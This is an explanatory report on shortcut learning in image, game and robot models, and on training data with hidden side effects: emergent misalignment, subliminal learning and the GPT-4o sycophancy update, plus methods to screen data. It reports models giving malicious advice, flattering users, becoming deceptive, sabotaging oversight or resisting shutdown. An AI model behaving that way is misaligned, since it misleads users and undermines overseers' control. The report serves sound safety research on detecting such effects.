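Some shortcuts even raise the held-out score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

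The held-out score was also higher than the network's score on either hospital alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Mount Sinai patients were far more likely to have the label, so a network could raise its score on the combined test by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. Another network identified the hospital from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time for both sources.

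To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
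| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer choosing by the held-out score would pick the last dataset, which did worst in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each score there is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way. But the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a clue. Mixing simulated and recorded data can create the same kind of clue, such as the smooth traces in the landing example.

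### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In the X-ray data, using the hospital as a cue improved the score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from cases where different rules score equally well on the held-out test, as with the shadow. It calls a training process underspecified if the process could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of its examples, can determine which of these models the developer gets.

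"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the copies looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies typically gave different labels to about half of the images.

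Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the starting point of their fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

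The 50 classifiers' uneven performance on pixelated images is the evidence of underspecification. If all of them had done equally badly, the images might have contained too little information. A developer can repeat the experiment by training several copies of a model and comparing them on unusual inputs. Disagreement shows that the data and training process do not determine how the model treats those inputs, but agreement proves much less, because every copy may have learned the same shortcut.

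### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin on the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with new levels, which a program can generate in any number. Adding levels doesn't help separate "get the coin" from "go to the right", because both succeed in every level.

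In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent can do much more towards that goal than one that has lost its skills, which might just fall into a pit.

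The agents' behavior changed greatly when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and adding more such levels helped further. Varying the coin's position within a limited area can also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent trained on those levels could find coins anywhere in a level.

These figures do not give a general rule for how many counterexamples a dataset needs. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the upper-right region of a maze. The agents kept using location as a clue until that region was quite large, even though the corner itself was no longer a reliable guide.

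Scores in such tests need a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. Some of these successes may have been accidental, because an agent that only runs to the right will often touch the coin in passing. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

### What current robot models learn

The X-ray networks and game agents are small by today's standards, but the same problem has appeared since 2025 in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions.

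Models that scored over 90% on the standard test often fell to zero when the researchers moved the objects further. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on empty space. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. In one group of tasks, the stronger model, Pi 0.5, succeeded in 38% of trials with moved objects, while two others scored zero.

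Zhou and colleagues concluded that the instruction had little influence. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after it changed the target named in the instruction and the models continued with the original task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more complicated explanation. In 69% of 381 attempts by Pi 0.5 at altered tasks, the robot followed a movement familiar from training, sometimes one from a different task. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27% and moved without a clear plan in 4%.

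The instruction therefore often matters, but mainly because it selects a familiar movement, which vision then adjusts. When two objects were swapped and also shifted slightly, the robot tracked the shifted object in the familiar place instead of the one named in the instruction in all nine trials.

The structure of the training data helps explain both results. In most groups of LIBERO tasks, either the instruction or the scene layout is enough to identify the task. In the group where all tasks share one layout, only the instruction identifies the task. A model can therefore succeed in training without combining the two to work out a new movement. Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original data from 25% to 100%, but success with swapped objects or new goals stayed at least 34 percentage points below that on familiar tasks.

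Language models face the same risk, as with the Claude model that did well on Anthropic's blackmail test but misbehaved in less similar situations.

### Is the learning algorithm at fault?

One could argue that the fault lies in the algorithm's bias towards the wrong rule, since the data never forced any of these models to learn it. In CoinRun, the intended function fitted the data just as well. Langosco and colleagues partly agree. They argue that simplified or partial versions of a goal are so common in complex environments that the outcome depends mostly on which ones are easiest for an algorithm to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a compatible formal claim that if the same behaviour is optimal for two goals throughout training, the agent may, but need not, pursue the wrong one in new conditions.

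In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it generalised by colour rather than shape. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted, and nothing in the training data told the agent which choice was correct.

Developers can influence which function the training algorithm favors. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, assume that a small, simple network can learn only superficial patterns, and use its predictions to steer a larger network away from them. This is a risk when the intended rule is itself simple. For example, if a sensor reports the weight on an aircraft's wheels, a small network may correctly predict "landed" from it, and the method could then steer the larger network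 away from the correct rule.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model trained on one group of tasks seen from the left and another seen from the right. When the views were swapped, the model never completed the task it was given, and often performed a task it had learned from that view instead. The paper's method, DILL, first trains a separate network to represent what is happening in a scene regardless of how the scene looks. The robot model then learns to predict these representations as well as the right movements. This raised the success rate from zero to 58%.

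DILL and a simpler model with the same architecture and the same extra training images had almost identical success rates on familiar scenes, at about 82%. When the camera, lighting, background or image noise changed, DILL averaged 69% and the simpler model 38%. The training method can therefore matter a great deal even when the data are the same.

The objection is right that data alone do not determine the result. But the developer still has to convey what is intended, and DILL does this with altered images that show which changes to ignore. If someone wrongly included a change that mattered, such as the colour of a traffic light, the model would learn to ignore that too. The advantage of changing the data is that the wrong rule then produces errors that a held-out test can detect, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

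### Breaking the correlation in the generator

In the shadow example, the developer can add pedestrians on overcast days and shadows cast by trees and lamp posts, so that the shadow rule fails on some training examples. But if only 1% of the pedestrians lack a shadow, a model that relies on shadows still finds 99% of them, so the developer has to score the pedestrians without shadows separately.

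More variety does not automatically break a correlation. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, study datasets made by combining several smaller ones, which is how developers assemble most large robot datasets. Suppose two such sets share no tasks and no camera positions, and within each set the task and camera are independent. The researchers measure the link between task and camera, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

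4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the two sets, measured in bits. With one task and one camera position in each set, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera reveals the task completely. With two equally common tasks and two equally common camera positions in each, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. But the camera position still reveals which set an example came from, and so rules out half of the tasks. Adding variety within each set never removes this clue, whereas showing the same tasks from both sets of cameras does.

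Xing and colleagues tested this with a real robot. They fine-tuned the Pi 0 model on two objects, each seen from a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the model succeeded in only 20% of trials and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that view. Adding a third object, seen from both cameras, raised success on the original objects to 75% and stopped the robot from choosing the wrong task. Artificially generating the missing views raised success from 20% to 55%. In a simulated experiment, by contrast, increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten made a model fail completely, because each task had its own camera position.

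Chen and colleagues added pairs of examples in which the same instruction requires different movements because the objects are in different places. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. The improvement came from the variety of layouts and from a training procedure that processes both members of each pair together.

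In one group of simulated tasks, their first attempt at such pairs mirrored the scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image, so the model received similar inputs with different correct answers, as with the smooth wet landing. Success on the ordinary test fell from 94% to 24%. They fixed this by mirroring the scenes from left to right or shifting the objects, which made the difference visible.

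Breaking one correlation leaves the others in place. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* tried to remove known clues to where X-rays of patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia came from. It avoided large age differences, used better-quality images and cropped them to the lungs. The networks still learned to use differences between the sources, and the researchers could only guess which differences.

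### Changing one factor at a time

A simulator makes it easy to test for a suspected shortcut. The developer renders a scene twice with the same random seed, changing only the shadow. If the network brakes in one version but not the other, the shadow affects its decision. Making the same change in a recorded image requires an editing tool or a generative model. Gauerhof's thesis includes one, ReverseVAE, that can alter chosen visual attributes of an image, but an edited image may also contain unintended changes.

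Some of the changes to the inputs should leave the correct answer the same, and others should alter it. A model that ignores an input will pass every test of the first kind on that input. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instructions changed the average success rate of a robot model called ACT by less than 1%, compared with a drop of about 19–24% for Pi 0.5. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores the instructions, rather than being more robust to rewording. Asking for a different object in the same scene could distinguish the two explanations.

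A test can change two things at once, and a drop in success may then be blamed on the wrong one. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) made objects heavier and changed the instruction to signal this. One model's success fell from 71% to 12%, but using the new wording with an object of normal weight caused nearly as large a drop. The extra weight reduced success by at most a further 8 percentage points in any of the models.

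*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that robots could still complete a task after such a change while moving quite differently. A test that records only success would miss a longer path or jerkier movement, which may matter near people.

Tests that change one factor at a time cover only the scenes and factors that the developer tries. They can also miss a shortcut when another clue leads to the same answer. If a network brakes for either a shadow or a reflection on the road, and an image contains both, removing one doesn't change the decision. To detect the shortcut, the developer would have to remove both together or add each separately to an empty road.

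### Testing on an independent source

Data from another source can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from new hospitals. Networks trained on a dataset from a single region, which the researchers expected to contain fewer misleading correlations, also did well on held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere.

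The new source has to be independent of the suspected shortcut. Two driving simulators from different companies may use the same game engine and draw shadows the same way. Recordings from another city are a better test, unless they were all filmed on sunny days. *Colosseum V2* compared simulated results with those from a physical robot on five tasks and found similar overall trends, although the simulator did not predict the exact success rates.

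A model can do poorly on independent data without having used a shortcut, because the new cases may be harder or labeled differently. It can also do well without having learned the intended function. Zech and colleagues note that many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects the tube could pass tests at many hospitals, but it would miss patients who haven't been treated yet, whom doctors most need it to find.

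### Finding out which features the model uses

A simple way to look for a shortcut is to train a second model without the input that should matter. *LangForce* (2026) did this with a robot model, hiding all instructions during training. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model given the instructions. A developer therefore cannot treat a good score on those tasks as evidence that a model follows instructions. The model given instructions may still have used them, but it could have done almost as well without them.

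Other methods examine the trained model itself. Attribution maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Zech and colleagues used similar maps and found that their network for identifying hospitals responded strongly to a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The network could still have identified the hospital without the marker, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so.

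An attribution map can also suggest the wrong rule. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its actions and another that predicted its future reward. The reward predictor gave its highest values at the end wall, and its attribution map highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. This suggested that the agent had learned to go to the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Its actions followed the rule "move right", even though its predicted reward was highest at the wall.

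Changing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than a map. Chen and colleagues replaced part of Pi 0.5's internal state with the corresponding part from another task. The robot's arm ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 trials without the replacement. The replaced state therefore influences which object the arm approaches, but it does not fully explain the robot's behaviour, because the robot never completed the other task. Finding one feature that a model uses also does not rule out others that nobody has looked for.

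## Can harmless-looking examples teach unwanted behaviour, and can this be seen in advance?

A driving network that relies on shadows makes braking mistakes, so a developer knows to look for them on the road. Fine-tuning a language model, however, can change behaviour unrelated to the subject of the examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions business-skill examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The examples made the model less honest, which became clear only after its release.

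Research on such side effects grew out of two findings from 2025. In one, training on examples with a narrow fault made a model behave maliciously in general. In the other, a model acquired a preference from training on lists of numbers with no visible fault.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. In one example, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the answer also gives every user of the computer full access to the copy. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

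*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two control experiments that narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second control is more informative because the code was still insecure but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the answers implied about the assistant, as well as from the code itself. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

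The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For every question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. A copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that someone who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

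Training on any of the sets of wrong advice made the model misaligned, and training on the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern because subtle errors are harder for reviewers to catch. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, because obviously wrong training data led to more absurd answers, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

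The share of bad examples also matters. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the code datasets it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure.

Models can also become misaligned without bad answers to imitate. o3-mini, a reasoning model, became misaligned when the OpenAI team trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In another experiment, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the 44-question test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the change.

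The damage to the insecure-code model was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on good data from another domain can thus improve a model's general behaviour while leaving more of the original fault than retraining on data from the same domain.

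### Why a narrow fault spreads

The examples fit at least two rules: "write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before" and "be malicious". The held-out test cannot distinguish between them if it contains only programming tasks, as with the shortcuts in driving and robotics. The question is why training so often leads to the broader rule.

The OpenAI team investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They examined the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their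 misalignment.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Training on wrong answers then strengthens a malicious character, because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss, but a model imitating that character also recommends robbing banks. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination, which fits Anthropic's suspicion that Claude had fallen back on fiction about AI.

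Forgetting is a rival explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that any further training on different data can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier, including its safety training. This probably contributes, but two of the OpenAI results are hard to explain by forgetting alone. Equally large sets of correct answers did not cause misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was not broadly misaligned at first, but became so after training on wrong advice, much like the ordinary version.

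This question is still open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing accounts are based on different datasets, models and training methods, so nobody can test them directly against each other. It proposes a benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and measures how far eight kinds of behaviour change.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A reviewer who knows enough about security could at least find the holes in the code. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves nothing comparable to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

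1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats", and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, learns from the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists of numbers for each dataset. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to as much as 50.4% when the researchers used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing.

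The preference is not visible in the numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) counted the numbers produced by a Qwen model that preferred pandas and found peaks at sequences such as 123 and 678, but a control dataset had almost the same peaks. Strict filtering also does little to stop the preference from being passed on. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original format filter removed 23–38% of the number data, but the preference was still transferred.

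Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how numbers can carry a preference. They recorded the teacher's internal activations with the instruction and with a neutral one, and took the average difference. This difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The vector for "cats" makes the model more likely to mention cats in conversation, but it also slightly changes which random numbers the model tends to produce. Learning the same shift helps the student predict the teacher's numbers, and also gives it the preference for cats.

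Several experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, students no longer acquired the preference. Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on. The account also explains why a different model usually learns nothing from the numbers, since "cats" has different side effects on that model's number choices.

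### When the preference does not transfer

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student learns. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A.

Here B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. In the wolf experiment, the preference rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

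The system prompt matters too. The table gives the share of answers that mention wolves, at rank 32.

| Prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| none | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The figures are high only where a named assistant appears in both training and testing. The 19.9% in the first row is probably close to the model's usual rate under the ChatGPT prompt rather than a sign of partial transfer, because training without a prompt gives nearly the same figure under that prompt. A developer who tested the first student with any prompt except the original one could easily conclude that the data were harmless.

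Blank and colleagues found two more conditions for transfer. Plain gradient descent did not pass on the preference, because a few very large gradients outweighed the weak signal. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, avoided this. Some preferences also failed to transfer, apparently because the model had no useful direction for them. For 16 animals, the effect of adding the teacher's vector to the untrained model predicted fairly well which preferences the student would acquire (correlation 0.75). *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) likewise found several measurements that predict transfer within the same model, though they largely overlap.

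Subliminal learning still seems to be a practical concern, although Nief and colleagues conclude that it is a fragile artefact of LoRA. Many developers use LoRA, and the original study also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

Using a different model to generate the data is a sensible precaution, but it offers less protection for ordinary text than for numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a finding that natural language can carry a trait between models with different architectures. It also followed seven traits through successive generations of models. The traits mostly faded or held steady, unlike the errors in model collapse, which grow. Where a trait did grow, the quality of the model's writing fell.

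### An over-agreeable assistant

Unwanted behaviour can also come from scores that look reasonable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and started restoring the old version on 28 April.

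The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

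0.9 − 0.4w for honesty and 0.7 + 0.2w for flattery.

Training favours honesty as long as w, the weight on approval, is below one third. Two changes that each give approval a weight of 0.2 are harmless separately, but if they add up to 0.4, training favours flattery, even if nobody wrote a bad example or gave a careless rating.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not measure sycophancy and did not catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one might expect if the model had learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release, even when the metrics look good.

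### Reading the examples before training

The easiest check is to search the data for suspicious words or ask people or language models to read it. Ye and colleagues tested how well readers can predict the side effects of training on a dataset. They built a pipeline that searches for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that, when used for training, change a model's behaviour in a way readers do not expect. It produced 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm.

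Machine-learning researchers then examined 64 of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each one caused. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86%, although larger models were not reliably better. The pipeline had selected data that was hard to judge, so both figures could be higher on ordinary data. Even so, careful expert review is weak evidence that a dataset has no side effects.

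*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people can't find the pattern in purely subliminal data by inspecting it, and that researchers have to use the model itself to measure it. There are two main ways to do this for individual examples.

The first uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. Let v be this direction, a(x, y) the activations for question x with the answer y from the dataset, and y′ the answer that the untrained model would give. The projection difference is

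v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

The measure is how much further the dataset's answer lies towards the trait than the model's own answer. If the dataset's answer scores 3.0 and the model's own scores 2.9, training on the dataset's answer will probably change little, whereas 3.0 against 1.0 is a reason to look closer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this can flag examples that language-model content filters miss.

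The second method, influence estimation, asks how a behaviour would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. If φ measures the behaviour and L is the loss on the example, the estimate is

−∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

The gradient ∇L describes how training on the example changes the weights, ∇φ describes which weight changes would increase the behaviour, and H corrects for the curvature of the loss. A large positive result means that training on the example increases the behaviour. The calculation requires a trained model, so a developer has to do at least a trial run first.

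In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. For each method, they removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how malicious it was. This substantially reduced maliciousness in every case. The best method was a combination that estimates each example's influence on a persona vector.

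| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | At the same speed, for a million |
|---|---|---|
| persona vector, dataset's answer only | 57 | 16 hours |
| projection difference | 142 | 39 hours |
| influence on a persona vector | 1,170 | 14 days |
| ordinary influence estimate | 1,161 | 13 days |

The methods that need less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence estimates, so a developer could use them to screen a large set and run influence estimates only on the flagged examples. But the researchers knew which trait they were looking for, and half of each dataset was bad. Finding a few harmful examples of an unknown kind is much harder. The ranking of examples may also not carry over to another model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that which ones cause the most depends on the model.

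### Predicting the effect of a whole dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict what a dataset would do without training on it. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method resembles the steering experiments with subliminal learning, but it needs only the dataset and the untrained model:

1. Run every example through the untrained model and record the hidden state, the model's internal list of numbers, at the last token of the example.
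2. Average these hidden states over the dataset, separately for each layer, to get a signature h.
3. Ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and replace its activations a at every layer with a + α · h, where α sets the strength.
4. Sample ten answers to each question and count how often the suspected behaviour appears.

The researchers applied this to datasets from models with a hidden preference, after people and language models had removed examples that seemed related to that preference. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found nothing in the remaining examples, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. It is unsurprising that the keyword search failed, since the earlier filtering had removed the obvious words.

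For Qwen3-14B, the results were mixed.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but predicted a rise of about 13 percentage points, when the actual rise was 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost vanished. A rule that always predicted a rise would also have got the direction right in three of the four cases.

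Training on the ordinary comparison data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%. The hidden signal may therefore have pushed the model slightly towards New York, while something common to both datasets pushed it strongly away. If so, the method detected the signal but missed the larger effect. It also wrongly predicted no notable change from the ordinary data.

The choice of strength α is another weak point. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which their appendix describes as the one from the highest strength at which the model still wrote coherently. With four examples from the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the output turned into nonsense. They also set a prediction to zero when it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. A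 developer would have to choose both the strength and the threshold before knowing how the trained model will behave.

In a second experiment, the researchers measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around its safety training. The rate before training was 40.75%.

| Training data | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|
| harmless instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
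| harmless instructions on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that all four sets would make the model less safe, but the two it ranked most dangerous were the least dangerous. Secure code did more harm than insecure code on this test. This does not contradict the earlier controls, because the test measured whether the model gives in to an attack, not whether it volunteers malicious advice.

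Every hidden-preference dataset consisted entirely of examples from the biased model. The researchers left mixtures with ordinary data to future work, and the averaging in step 2 suggests that these will be difficult. If a share p of the examples carries the signal, the signature becomes

h = h_ordinary + p · (h_biased − h_ordinary).

When p is 5%, the relevant difference is a twentieth as large. A developer would have to multiply the strength by 20 to restore it, but this would also amplify the ordinary part of the signature, and the model became incoherent at a strength of about 3. Methods that score each example separately do not have this problem.

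The method's advantage is speed. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of computing time on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for actual training. But 2,519 seconds is only about 42 minutes, so it can also be practical to train a model of this size and look at the result.

### Training a small model first

Trial fine-tuning means training a small model on the dataset and testing that model before training the intended one. Ye and colleagues did this for thousands of candidate datasets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Many of the side effects they found also appeared in larger models and in other model families, so trials on a small model can help predict side effects in others.

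The trial needs a control, such as a comparable dataset without the suspicious part, because ordinary training also changes behaviour. Without one, the developer of the New York data would see that the preference had collapsed and attribute this to the hidden signal. The trial should also use the training method and system prompts planned for the real model. A trial with full fine-tuning, or with LoRA at the wrong rank, could miss a subliminal preference that the real model would then acquire.

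If the trained model misbehaves, the developer can leave out parts of the data and train again, as Kowal and colleagues did with their highest-scoring examples. Suppose a dataset has three equal parts, and two contain subtly wrong health advice. Leaving out either bad part still leaves half of the examples wrong, twice the share that was enough to cause misalignment in OpenAI's experiment. The model will probably still be misaligned in both trials, so neither part will look responsible. To find the cause, the developer has to leave out both bad parts together or train on each part separately.

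A trial can also reveal changes inside the model before they affect its answers. In OpenAI's mixtures, the toxic-persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Tracking this kind of activity could give early warning, but only of misbehaviour whose internal features researchers already know.

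### Ranking suspicious data or certifying clean data

Developers can already use these methods to decide which data to examine first. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 datasets have a harmful side effect, and that a reviewing model classifies 86% of both the harmful and the harmless datasets correctly. The 86% is Ye and colleagues' figure from a different task, used here only for illustration. The model would flag about 9 harmful datasets and 139 harmless ones. Only about 6% of the flagged datasets would be harmful, but a developer could find most of the harmful ones by examining 148 datasets instead of 1,000.

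The other 852 would still include one or two harmful datasets, and the developer would not know which. To certify a dataset as clean, a method would have to be known to miss very few harmful datasets, including those with only a small amount of bad data and those that teach behaviours nobody has thought to test. No method has been shown to do this. The certificate would also apply only to a particular model and training procedure, because the same list of numbers can change one model's favourite animal but not another's.

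## What do safety standards and the law ask a developer to show?

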